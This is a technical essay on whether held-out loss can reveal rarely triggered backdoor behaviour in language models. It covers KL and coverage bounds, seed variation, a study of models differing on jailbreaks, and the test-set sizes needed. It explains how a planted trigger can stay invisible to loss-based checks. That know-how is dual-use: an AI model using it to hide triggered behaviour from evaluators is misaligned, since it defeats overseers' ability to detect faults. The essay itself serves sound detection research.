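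Small shifts in such rates can come close to Pinsker's limit. Canonne uses a fair coin and a slightly biased one to show that no smaller constant would work in the inequality. If the data on A are fair coin tosses and the model gives heads a probability of 0.713, the KL is 0.1 nats and the TV is 0.213, just under the 0.22 limit in the table.

Ordinary training may not produce a model that is perfect outside A and terrible on it. Real models make errors in many kinds of contexts, and those errors account for part of δ. But δ is only the total excess loss, so someone who knew nothing else about the model couldn't rule out that most of it came from A. Someone who deliberately adds a backdoor can also choose A, so in that case there is little reason to expect errors to be spread evenly.

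### The coverage profile

A mean can conceal a few very bad cases, and Chen and colleagues study a quantity that counts those cases directly. Their coverage profile concerns whole responses to prompts. Draw a prompt c and a response y from the data, and ask whether the model gives the response at most 1/N of its true probability:

Cov_N = probability that p(y|c)/q(y|c) ≥ N.

A high value is bad because it means the model often gives real responses much too little probability. If Cov_100 is 0.03, the model gives 3% of the responses drawn from the data a probability that is at least 100 times too low.

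The researchers chose this measure because of Best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a scoring function picks the best. A model that makes good responses 100 times too rare needs roughly 100 times as many attempts to find one. The researchers prove that Best-of-N does nearly as well as the comparison distribution if Cov_M is low and N is somewhat larger than M. Conversely, they prove that for any model there is a task on which Best-of-N falls short of the comparison distribution by at least half of Cov_2N.

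KL divergence and the coverage profile describe the same random quantity, ln(p(y|c)/q(y|c)). Its mean is the KL, and the profile gives the probability that it is at least ln N. For N above e, a low mean limits this probability:

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e).

This resembles the argument that at most δ/t of the mass can have a KL above t, except that the log ratio for a single response can be negative, which the e in the formula accounts for. To prove the bound, let r = p/q and f(r) = r·ln r − r + 1. This function is never negative, and its average under q is the KL. The cases with r ≥ N contribute at least (ln N − 1 + 1/N)·Cov_N to this average, and dropping the 1/N gives the formula.

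The bound falls slowly as N grows because it depends on the logarithm of N. With a KL of 1 nat for the whole response, at most 28% of responses can have a probability 100 times too low, and at most 7.8% can have one a million times too low. For the bound to fall to 1%, N would have to be about 7 × 10^43.

Chen and colleagues show that a worst-case pair of distributions comes close to the bound. Suppose the data produce an unusual response with probability 0.01 and a normal one otherwise, while the model produces the unusual response with probability 0.00001. The model makes it 1,000 times too rare, so Cov_1000 is 0.01. The KL is only 0.059 nats, and dividing it by ln(1000/e) gives a bound of 0.01001, about 0.1% above the actual value.

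The profile is no better than the loss at revealing failures after a rare trigger. Like top-1 error, it can rise by at most the probability of the triggered prompts, however badly the model predicts the responses, whereas KL keeps rising as those predictions get worse.

The team's example with two outcomes shows how much KL and Cov_N can differ. Suppose the data produce a 1 with probability 0.001 and a 0 otherwise, and a model estimates the probability of a 1 by its frequency in 1,000 training examples. The training set has a 37% chance of containing no 1s. The model then gives 1s zero probability, and its KL from the data is infinite. The expected KL over possible training sets is therefore infinite too. Yet the outcome the model missed makes up only 0.1% of the data, so Cov_N is at most 0.001 for every N of 2 or more.

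This is called the missing mass problem. With more training examples, the data probably includes some 1s, and the model estimates their frequency to within a factor of two. With fewer, the data may include no 1s, but only if they are rare. Either way, with high probability, Cov_N is at most on the order of one over the number of examples.

### When KL improves and coverage worsens

Chen and colleagues also trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, and in one experiment the KL kept falling while coverage got worse. Each graph had a start, an end and eight layers of four nodes between them. In six of the layers, only one node led onwards. In the other two, two nodes led onwards, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered, so there were four valid paths.

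The training data contained only one of the four paths for each graph. In 90% of graphs, the correct choice at each fork was the even node in even-numbered layers and the odd node in odd-numbered layers. In the other 10%, the rule was reversed. The prompt distinguished the two groups only through the combined parity of a particular half of the nodes, which was too difficult for the model to learn. The researchers first trained the model on both groups in equal proportions, together with a third group where any valid path was correct. Then they fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture for 50,000 steps.

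Coverage improved at first and then got worse, while the KL fell throughout. To see why, suppose an idealised model has learned everything except which group a graph belongs to, so it splits its probability between two paths.

| Probability of the common rule's path | KL (nats) | Cov_3 | Chance that at least one of 8 samples is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.10 | 95.7% |

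Moving from an even split to 90/10 halves the average KL over all graphs, because the model improves on the common ones. On the uncommon graphs, the correct path's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which is ten times too low. Someone who can take eight samples and check them is better off with the even split, despite its higher KL.

In the experiment, choosing the training checkpoint with the lowest KL gave worse results for large N than choosing one by a tournament. The tournament compares each checkpoint with every other and counts the responses in the data to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. It picks the checkpoint whose highest count against any other is the smallest. This requires only the checkpoints' probabilities, not the unknown probabilities under the data distribution.

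Graphs that make up 10% of the data are much more common than a typical backdoor trigger. But the experiment shows that the loss can fall during ordinary training while predictions in a less common group get worse, even when no one has planted a harmful behaviour.

### Why divergence grows with length

So far, δ has been a loss per token, but many behaviours take a whole document. The chain rule for KL divergence connects the two. A model's probability for a document is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log ratio between data and model is a sum over tokens. Averaging over documents from the data gives

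KL(document) = Σ over positions t of E[ KL( p(·|first t−1 tokens) ‖ q(·|first t−1 tokens) ) ].

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the rule for two variables and applies it repeatedly to obtain the sum. The earlier tokens in each term come from the data, as they do in held-out loss. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) writes the same identity for reinforcement learning with the two distributions swapped, so the earlier tokens come from the model being trained.

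With an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the expected KL is 0.1 nats for a 10-token passage, 1 nat for 100 tokens, and 10 nats for 1,000 tokens. These values match those in the table for rare sets, so they allow the same total variation distances. Even without any rare set, this excess allows the model's distribution over 1,000-token documents to differ almost entirely from the data's.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) faces this difficulty when bounding the error in a measure of how similar a model's responses are to one another. If the KL per token stays the same, the bound grows with the square root of response length. The bound is informative only when the total KL is below 1 nat, and responses in CodeNet, one of the paper's datasets, can be hundreds of tokens long.

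Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCache*, measured how KL divergence accumulates between two versions of the same model. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, and compressing this cache saves memory but slightly changes the predictions. With one compression method, the KL between the full and compressed versions was about 0.023 nats per token. The total after 250 tokens was about 6 nats, which means the compressed version gave a typical output of the full version about 1/400 of the probability that the full version gave it.

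In tests of the same method on coding tasks, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping text stayed above 75% of its uncompressed value, but the share of outputs in a valid code format dropped to nearly zero. Yao and colleagues attribute this drop to the accumulated divergence. That is plausible, but harmless changes in wording could also produce 6 nats, and the KL alone can't distinguish the two cases.

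A large divergence over a document may not be visible in any short part of it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers tests that read only k tokens from a document of n tokens, and shows that their advantage in telling the model's text from the data is at most √(k·KL/(2n)), where KL is the total divergence over the document. If the total is 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, a test that reads 10 tokens has an advantage of at most about 0.22. A model can therefore have a slight bias at every token that adds up over a long text, without writing any sentence that looks strange.

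The whole divergence can also come from a few documents. In a second graph experiment, Chen and colleagues used graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers. Only one path was valid in 94% of the graphs, and the model learned these quickly. Another 5% had forks in half their layers, and the rule for choosing between nodes was too hard to learn from the available data. The final KL grew in proportion to path length, while the share of paths to which the model gave a probability at least 16 times too low stayed the same.

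If the model guessed at each fork on the difficult graphs, its probability for the correct path would be 16 times too low with 8 layers, 256 times with 16 and 4,096 times with 24. These graphs would contribute 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 nats to the average KL, but in all three cases the model would fail on the same 5% of prompts. For the longest paths, the bound from KL to coverage allows failures on as many as 23% of prompts, so it can greatly overstate how widespread the failures are.

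Some growth in KL with response length is unavoidable for certain kinds of model. The same researchers prove this for a simple class of next-token predictors. For any method of choosing a model from the class, there is a data distribution in the class for which the KL is at least H/(4n) with probability at least 25%, where H is the number of tokens in a response and n is the number of training examples.

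Their main theorem is more encouraging about coverage. If the data distribution belongs to the class of models considered, the bound on Cov_N for the model that best fits the training data does not depend explicitly on response length. One part of the bound shrinks as N grows, but the other part, which comes from missing mass, generally doesn't disappear until N is extremely large. Since this second part is at least of the order of one over the number of training examples, the theorem doesn't rule out complete failure on prompts too rare to appear in the training set. The assumption about the data distribution is also strong for natural language, and the researchers list it among their simplifications.

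The total KL over a document shows most directly how low the loss must be to rule out a rarely triggered behaviour. Suppose gibberish never follows the trigger in the data, but the model writes it 99% of the time. Applied to whole continuations, the inequality for behaviours absent from the data gives a KL of at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on a triggered document. The hedged model described earlier attains this minimum. In the million-document example, the loss alone could therefore rule out the behaviour only if the model's excess loss were known to be below 0.0000000046 nats per token, about two million times smaller than 0.01.

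## Why two models with equal loss can behave differently

The bound δ/ε compares a model with the true distribution, which nobody has. In practice, people compare two imperfect models, such as this week's checkpoint and last week's, and it is tempting to conclude from equal losses that little has changed. For two models q₁ and q₂, the difference in expected loss is

L(q₁) − L(q₂) = E[ KL( p(·|c) ‖ q₁(·|c) ) − KL( p(·|c) ‖ q₂(·|c) ) ], with c drawn from p.

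The difference between the two KL divergences can be negative even though neither divergence can, so lower loss in some contexts can cancel higher loss in others. Suppose q₁'s loss is 0.001 nats lower than q₂'s in 99.9% of contexts and 0.999 nats higher in the other 0.1%. Each group of contexts shifts the average by 0.000999 nats, in opposite directions, so the expected losses are equal. In the rare contexts, though, q₁ typically gives the real token only 37% of the probability that q₂ gives it.

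If a model gets worse by K nats on a fraction ε of tokens, an improvement of εK/(1−ε) nats on each of the other tokens keeps its overall loss the same. The trigger in the million-document example adds 10 nats to one token in ten million, so an improvement of 0.000001 nats per token would offset it, and a little extra training could easily provide that. If the extra training lowered the loss in ordinary contexts by 0.01 nats, the new checkpoint could be almost 10 nats worse than the old one on 0.1% of tokens and still have the same overall loss.

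Cancellation is limited because q₁ can't improve on q₂ by more than q₂'s excess loss, δ₂. The models have equal losses, so their excess losses are also equal, and q₁'s average KL on A is at most δ₂/ε. This bound is no stronger than the one for a single model.

Two models can even have equal losses in every context while making different predictions in all of them. If the data are tosses of a fair coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 and a model that gives it 0.4 both have an excess loss of 0.0204 nats. The losses are equal because the two errors differ only in direction, and for a fair coin the loss depends only on the size of the error.

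### Averaging two models

Averaging the predictions of those two coin models gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct. If both models had given 0.6, averaging would have changed nothing. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on how much the models disagree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses this to bound the disagreement between independently trained models.

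They work mainly with squared error. A model f predicts a number f(x) for each input x, the true value is y, and MSE(f) is the average of (y − f(x))². They define the disagreement between two models as

D = E[ (f₁(x) − f₂(x))² ],

and prove that

D = 2 · ( MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 · MSE(average) ),

where "average" is a model that predicts the mean of f₁(x) and f₂(x).

To prove the identity, let r₁ and r₂ be the two models' errors on one example. Then (r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − (r₁ + r₂)². The left side is the squared difference between the predictions, because y cancels. The averaged model's error is half of r₁ + r₂, so the last term is four times its squared error. Averaging over all examples gives the identity. Eaton and colleagues trace it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby on ensembles, which are sets of models that predict jointly. Researchers usually use it to bound an ensemble's error,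 but here the ensemble is only a device in the proof.

For the fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the identity gives the following.

| Predictions of f₁ and f₂ | MSE(f₁) | MSE(f₂) | MSE(average) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5. Two models that both predict 0.6 have the same expected losses as two models that predict 0.6 and 0.4, so only the loss of the averaged prediction distinguishes the two pairs. Models that predict 0.5 and 0.7 disagree as much as those that predict 0.6 and 0.4, even though their losses differ. The gap between two models' losses is therefore a poor measure of how much they disagree, and one also needs to know how much averaging their predictions would lower the loss.

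Sometimes one can limit that without computing it. If R is the lowest error in some family of predictors that contains the average, the average can't do better than R, and so

D ≤ 2 · ( MSE(f₁) − R ) + 2 · ( MSE(f₂) − R ).

The average of two neural networks with n internal nodes each is a network with 2n nodes. If both networks have nearly the lowest squared error possible at their size, the mean squared difference between their predictions, D, is at most about four times the reduction in error from doubling the size. For example, if doubling would lower the error by 0.001, D is at most about 0.004, so the predictions typically differ by at most about 0.06. The networks can have high error and still agree closely, provided that larger networks would hardly do better.

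This result is attractive because developers can measure how much larger models improve. But it assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, and ordinary training may fall well short of that.

The result also concerns the average over all inputs. Write D_A for the average squared difference on a rare set A. Squared differences are never negative, so D is at least ε·D_A, and

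D_A ≤ D/ε.

If the predictions are probabilities, D_A can't exceed 1, so the bound adds no information when ε is below D. With D = 0.004, two models could give opposite predictions, 0 and 1, on 0.4% of the data. If they gave opposite predictions on one input in ten million and agreed on the rest, D would be 0.0000001. Averaging their predictions would give an error lower than the mean of their two errors by a quarter of D.

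### The log-loss version

A similar inequality holds for log loss. At one position in a text, let a and b be the probabilities that q₁ and q₂ give to the observed token. A third model averages the two models' probabilities, so it gives that token (a+b)/2. The mean of the two models' losses exceeds the third model's loss by

ln( (a+b)/2 ) − ½ ln a − ½ ln b = −½ ln(1 − u²), where u = (a−b)/(a+b).

Because −ln(1−v) is at least v, this is at least u²/2. And because a + b is at most 2, u²/2 is at least (a−b)²/8. Averaging over positions gives

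( L(q₁) + L(q₂) )/2 − L(average) ≥ E[ (q₁(x|c) − q₂(x|c))² ] / 8.

Eaton and colleagues prove an inequality of this kind for all strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. The negative logarithm is strongly convex for probabilities up to 1.

Anyone with two models can compute the left side on a test set. If averaging their probabilities lowers the loss by 0.001 nats, the mean squared difference at the observed token is at most 0.008, so the two probabilities typically differ by no more than 0.09. On a rare set that makes up a fraction ε of tokens, the limit on the mean squared difference is 0.008/ε. This gives no information if ε is below 0.8%, because the squared difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

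The factor of 1/8 makes the bound very loose for improbable tokens. If one model gives the observed token a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it 0.0001, averaging lowers the loss by 1.6 nats, while the inequality guarantees only about 0.00001. A small benefit from averaging therefore rules out more disagreement than the inequality alone does, including frequent disagreements by a factor of 100.

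Two models can have equal loss, and averaging them can bring no benefit, even when they disagree about tokens that were not observed. Suppose that in every context in a set A, both models give each ordinary token 1% of its true probability. One model puts the remaining 99% on a German word that never occurs in those contexts, and the other puts it on a symbol that never occurs there either. The averaged model also gives each ordinary token 1% of its true probability, so all three have exactly the same loss in every context in A, although the total variation distance between the two original models is 0.99.

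A low excess loss prevents this in common contexts but not in a rare set, as the worst-case model in the previous section showed.

One can avoid the problem by comparing the two models' whole next-token distributions, for instance by averaging the KL divergence from one to the other over a sample of contexts. This doesn't require observed next tokens, but a trigger that isn't in the sample has no effect on the average.

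### Models that differ only in their random seed

Models trained with different random seeds are a natural test case, because their final losses are usually close. The seed determines a model's initial weights, the order of its training data, or both. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. Later researchers have used the terms "predictive multiplicity" and "underspecification". In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) review this work, citing findings that models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on individual predictions (Zhong and colleagues, 2021; D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) and generalise differently to unfamiliar data (McCoy and colleagues, 2020).

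The disagreement has limits. Eaton and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Gorecki and Hardt in which 50 large language models agreed with one another much more than they would have if their errors had been random.

Those comparisons mostly concern accuracy. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared whole next-token distributions. They trained Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters with five seeds per size, and computed the KL divergence between models with different seeds on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. At first, every model gave all tokens roughly equal probability. Between training steps 16 and 256, the models learned how common each token is and became more alike. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they began to use context and diverged sharply. After that they slowly became more alike again,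 except for the smallest models, which ended about as far apart as they had started.

Loss fell throughout, so for over a thousand steps the models fit the data better while their predictions became less alike. This is possible because models that predict only from token frequencies all make the same errors. As they learn to use context, each makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors differ between models.

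Fehlauer and colleagues also grouped positions by how common the next token was. Models trained from different seeds ended up fairly similar where the next token was common, but further apart than before training where it was rare, even though their loss on rare tokens had fallen almost steadily. Untrained models are a slightly unfair baseline, since they agree only because their predictions are all close to uniform. Rare tokens also don't always occur in rare contexts, because an unusual word can follow a very common phrase. The larger models became more alike late in training, so the result may be weaker at the sizes that companies deploy.

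Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, provide more direct evidence of cancellation. They compared the log-probabilities that models assign to 10,000 texts averaging 972 bytes. At the end of training, they estimated a KL divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in seed, after excluding two of the nine seeds because of spikes in training loss. For comparison, in a different set of models, the median divergence between a model and its fine-tuned version was 0.40 bits per byte.

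Their method subtracts each model's average log-probability over all the texts before comparing models, so a constant gap in loss between two seeds doesn't affect the estimate. Only variation in the gap from text to text does. By their formula, 0.1 bits per byte means that the gap between two models' total losses on a text typically differs from the average gap by about 12 nats. Relative to that average, one seed does better on some texts and the other does better on others. These differences are modest compared with the texts' entropy of roughly 480 nats each, and come to about 0.05 nats per token if a token is four bytes. They are also spread over ordinary text, though an average over a whole text can't show whether a few tokens account for most of the difference.

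### Different responses to the same jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Chang and colleagues tested whether models trained in the same way comply with the same jailbreaks. They started from 75 models of 1 billion parameters each, made with 25 data recipes and three pretraining seeds per recipe. A data recipe is a training corpus and the choices made in filtering and mixing it. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

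The team then sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. A separate model, WildGuard, labelled every response as a refusal or not. For each pair of models, they correlated the non-refusal rates across prompts and corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models have in common, besides the safety data | Average correlation |
|---|---|
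| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Most of the drop in correlation comes from repeating the pretraining with another seed, and changing the data as well lowers it only slightly further. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. If a prompt drew a non-refusal from one model at least nine times out of ten, it also did so 75% of the time with another model from the same pretraining run, but only 61% of the time with a model from another run on the same data. The differences are consistent enough that non-refusal rates on 50 random prompts were sufficient to identify, with 98% accuracy, which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from.

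The data recipe accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance in a model's average non-refusal rate and the pretraining run for 32%, although both estimates are very uncertain. Models can therefore fail in different places even when their shared recipe largely determines how often they fail.

The paper reports little about how close these models' losses were, and only in its appendices. Before safety training, the three original runs of the main recipe had an average final held-out loss of 2.6551, and after step 10,000 each stayed within 0.0083 of the average of the three. Chang and colleagues don't give losses for the safety-trained models, whose responses they compared, or check whether runs with closer losses respond more similarly. The experiment is thus about models whose losses were nearly equal before safety training. Two rounds of safety training on the same pretraining run gave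 almost identical results, so the differences in behaviour probably come from pretraining.

The team also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. Small variations in how graphics processors calculate made the weights differ from the first step onward. The two repeats finished with losses of 2.6489 and 2.6522. After safety training, models from the original run and its repeats had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same recipe. Trying to reproduce a model exactly therefore still produced one that had almost the same loss but complied with noticeably different prompts.

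WildGuard labelled 53% of responses as non-refusals on average, but a correction based on human labels puts the figure at about 28%. Such errors could inflate the correlation between models from the same run, because these models write very similar responses. Two authors therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. On their labels, without the correction for sampling noise, the correlation was 0.635 for models from the same run and 0.479 for models from different runs. The difference of 0.156 has a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, so it appears to be real, but its size is uncertain.

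Jailbreak prompts are presumably rare in pretraining text, so the experiment shows that models with similar losses can behave differently on unusual prompts, but not that they differ only there. On harmless prompts, the correlation for the main recipe was 0.988 within a pretraining run and 0.851 between runs, a drop nearly as large as the one for jailbreaks. Many of these harmless prompts come from tests for exaggerated refusals, so they aren't typical requests either, but Kishino and colleagues also found differences between seeds on ordinary text.

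Differences in refusal also don't have to reflect large differences in probability. Whether a model refuses a request often depends on the first few words of its response, and if refusing and complying are about equally likely, a small shift in their probabilities can noticeably change how often it refuses. Some of the disagreement that Chang and colleagues found may therefore come from small differences that exist in most contexts and happen to matter on these prompts.

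## Whether a finite held-out set would register the change

The bounds so far concern expected loss, but developers measure average loss on a particular test set. That average may not reflect a rare behaviour, either because the test set contains no text with the trigger or because the effect of the text that does contain it is too small to distinguish from random variation in the loss.

### The chance that the test set contains the trigger

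Suppose a share η of documents contain the trigger, and the test set has n documents, each an independent draw from p. A single document lacks the trigger with probability 1−η, so

P(no document has the trigger) = (1−η)^n ≈ e^(−ηn).

The same formula holds for n independent contexts, with ε in place of η. But contexts within one document aren't independent, so it is safer to count documents.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu et al., 2026) used a fairly large test set of 204,800 sequences of about 4,096 tokens each, or 0.838 billion tokens in total. If one sequence in a million contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of the 204,800 does is about 18.5%. If each sequence held four documents, and one document in a million had the trigger, the chance would be 56%. Many test sets are much smaller. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al.,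 2025) used 1,024 sequences. If one sequence in a million had the trigger, a set of that size would include it about 0.1% of the time.

If a search of the test set doesn't find the trigger, the trigger may still occur elsewhere, but it can't be very common. The highest η that would produce this result at least 5% of the time solves (1−η)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives ηn ≈ 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on η is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is one in 68,000 for 204,800 sequences and one in 340 for 1,024. Lowering it to one in a million would require three million sequences without the trigger.

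The rule requires the tester to recognise the trigger or the failure it causes. If a tester checks every sequence for an abnormally high loss and finds none, the limit applies to failures of that size, whatever triggers them. The rule also assumes that documents are independent. A strange string may occur mostly on a few websites, and if the test set includes or leaves out whole websites, the chance of missing the string is higher than the formula gives.

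### Sampling error, seed noise and checkpoint noise

Even if a test set contains the trigger, the measured loss may barely change. In the million-document example, the unhedged model's loss on a triggered document is 1,000 nats higher. One such document among 0.838 billion tokens raises the measured loss by 0.0000012 nats per token.

Some sequences are easier to predict than others, so the measured loss depends on which ones the test set includes. Let s be the standard deviation of loss across sequences. The variances of independent losses add, so the sum of n losses has variance ns², and their mean has variance s²/n and standard error s/√n. Ajroldi and colleagues estimated this standard error at 0.00063 nats for a model with 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens, which implies that s is about 0.285. The triggered document moves the mean by about 1/500 of a standard error.

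The random seed also causes variation. The team trained this model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats in the final loss. They attributed 0.00267 of it to the seeds, after subtracting the variance due to the finite test set. The subtraction hardly changes the figure, but it seems questionable. They scored all the models on the same sequences, so most of the sampling error should be common to the five runs and not add to the spread between them. Seed noise was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes.

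Kim and colleagues found more seed noise in models with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. They trained five models for each way of varying the seed. The standard deviation was 0.0082 nats when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give about 0.0105. They see this as support for earlier findings that a little instability is enough to cause most of the variation. That may be right, but five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Assuming normally distributed losses, the 95% interval around 0.0082 runs from about 0.005 to 0.024.

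| Source of variation | Model | Standard deviation (nats per token) | Compared with a change of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 204,800 test sequences | 50 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 0.00063 | 630 times larger |
| Random seed | 50 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 0.00267 | 2,670 times larger |
| Random seed | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 0.0082 | 8,200 times larger |

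Fixing the seed doesn't necessarily help, since the two same-seed repeats by Chang and colleagues still differed by 0.0033 nats.

The loss also fluctuates within a single run, from one saved checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of fluctuation in benchmark scores. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the last few checkpoints of one run, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Developers can use the checkpoints of one run to estimate seed noise roughly, without training extra models.

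Averaging over checkpoints reduces this noise. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would be better for a larger model, and averaging raised the accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on a combined score for 30 benchmarks. For a rare trigger, the improvement would be far too small. Even if the noise in 30 checkpoints were independent, averaging them would reduce it only by a factor of 5.5, and the seed noise common to the whole run would remain.

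### How much test data a small change requires

The amount of data needed to detect a change Δ depends on how often one is willing to be wrong. A common choice is to accept false alarms 5% of the time and detect real changes 80% of the time. A measured change then counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real change to pass this threshold 80% of the time, its true size has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Setting Δ = 2.8 · s/√n and solving for n gives

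n = (2.8 · s/Δ)².

This assumes we already know the old model's expected loss. If we had to estimate it on a separate test set of the same size, each set would need twice as many sequences. With s = 0.285 and sequences of 4,096 tokens, the formula gives the following.

| Change to detect (nats per token) | Sequences needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,400 | 26 million |
| 0.001 | 640,000 | 2.6 billion |
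| 0.000001 | 640 billion | 2.6 quadrillion |

The amount of text in the last row is about 10,000 times what Souly and colleagues used to train their largest model. Because n depends on the square of Δ, a trigger that is ten times rarer requires a hundred times as much data.

More test data doesn't reduce seed noise, since each trained model has its own expected loss. With a seed noise of 0.00267 nats, detecting whether a change in the training data raises the average loss by 0.000001 nats, at the same error rates, would require training about 110 million models with the change and 110 million without it. With one model of each kind, one could reliably detect only differences of about 0.01 nats or more. A behaviour that adds 10 nats to each affected token would have to affect about one token in a thousand to produce a difference that large.

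### Comparing two models document by document

These calculations do not account for the fact that developers can usually test both models on the same documents and subtract the losses one document at a time. Doing so removes the variation that comes from some documents being harder than others.

Suppose the two models are identical outside A, as they could be if someone wrapped a model in a few lines of code that switch it to gibberish whenever a certain string appears. On every document without the trigger, the difference in loss is exactly zero, provided both models run with the same arithmetic. A single nonzero difference proves that the models differ, so the test set only needs to contain the trigger once. For an 80% chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger, n has to be ln 5/η, or 1.6 million documents. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 1.6 billion tokens instead of 2.6 quadrillion.

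The average difference is still a misleading summary. If one in a million 4,096-token sequences contains the trigger, the expected difference is 0.00000024 nats per token. Measured on 204,800 sequences, the average is zero 81.5% of the time and at least 0.0000012 otherwise, so it never equals the expected value. From a zero, we can conclude only that the trigger probably affects fewer than one sequence in 68,000.

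Retraining removes most of this advantage because it changes the loss slightly on nearly every document, so the differences outside A are no longer zero. In the seed comparison by Kishino and colleagues, these differences typically varied by about 0.05 nats per token on texts of about 1,000 bytes. This is smaller than 0.285, so pairing still helps, but detecting a change of 0.000001 nats would take about 20 billion such texts.

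Even if a test detected the change, we would learn little about A. If the seed noise is 0.00267 nats, two models trained with different seeds typically differ by about 0.004 nats in expected loss. A precise enough test would therefore find a difference between almost any two training runs, whether or not one of them had a backdoor.

### Looking at the largest differences

It's more useful to look for individual documents on which one model does much worse than the other. If the deviations that Kishino and colleagues found carry over to documents of 1,000 tokens, they would typically be 25 to 50 nats, depending on how strongly the differences at neighbouring tokens are correlated. If the deviations are normally distributed, the largest of 204,800 would be between 110 and 220 nats. A triggered document with 1,000 extra nats would be far above that range, even though its effect on the mean is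 too small to detect.

Real differences probably have a heavier tail than the normal distribution. For example, one model may have memorised a licence text or song lyric that the other hasn't, which could produce a very large gap without any backdoor. Someone would therefore have to read the documents at the top of the list, which is feasible for a few hundred.

This approach depends on three things. The trigger has to be in the test set, so the 18.5% applies again. The tester needs a comparison model without the behaviour, since two models trained on the same poisoned data may both do badly on the triggered document. And the behaviour must raise the loss a lot. The hedged model's 4.6 nats are much less than the usual difference between two seeds on a whole document. The tester could look for large differences at single tokens instead, but two models can easily differ by 4 nats on an unusual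 word, and a test set of 0.838 billion tokens would contain many such words.

### Testing a known trigger

If someone knows the trigger, the problem becomes easy. They can collect or write documents that contain it, measure the loss on those separately, and combine the results using the known share η:

estimated loss = (1−η) × (mean loss on ordinary documents) + η × (mean loss on triggered documents).

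This is stratified sampling. In the example, the average loss over a triggered document rises by 1 nat per token. If the losses of triggered documents vary about as much as those of the OpenEuroLLM sequences, the mean over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.03 nats, so the increase is easy to detect. Multiplying the increase by η gives its contribution to the overall loss to within about 0.00000003 nats. The loss on ordinary documents remains as uncertain as before, but this no longer matters because the tester can measure the triggered documents separately.

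Oversampling has the same effect. Making triggered documents 10,000 times more common in the test set and giving each 1/10,000 of its usual weight leaves the expected average unchanged.

Both methods require knowing what A is. Souly and colleagues could test for their backdoor because they had chosen the trigger. A tester who knew only that the trigger was a string of six ordinary keyboard characters would have about 735 billion candidates to try.

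### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Sometimes a tester knows which output to worry about but not which inputs cause it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied whether one can estimate the probability of such an output when it is too small to measure by random sampling. They were motivated partly by the possibility that rare inputs become more common after deployment.

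The experiments used very small transformers, with one, two or four layers. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. The model always output its highest-scoring token, and the task was to estimate how often this would be a particular target token. Each combination of distribution and model had 256 targets, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The true probabilities came from running the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, but the estimation methods could use the equivalent of only 2^16 (65,536) runs. With this budget, random sampling has a 48% chance of producing a one-in-100,000 target at least once, but only a 0.007% chance of producing a one-in-a-billion target.

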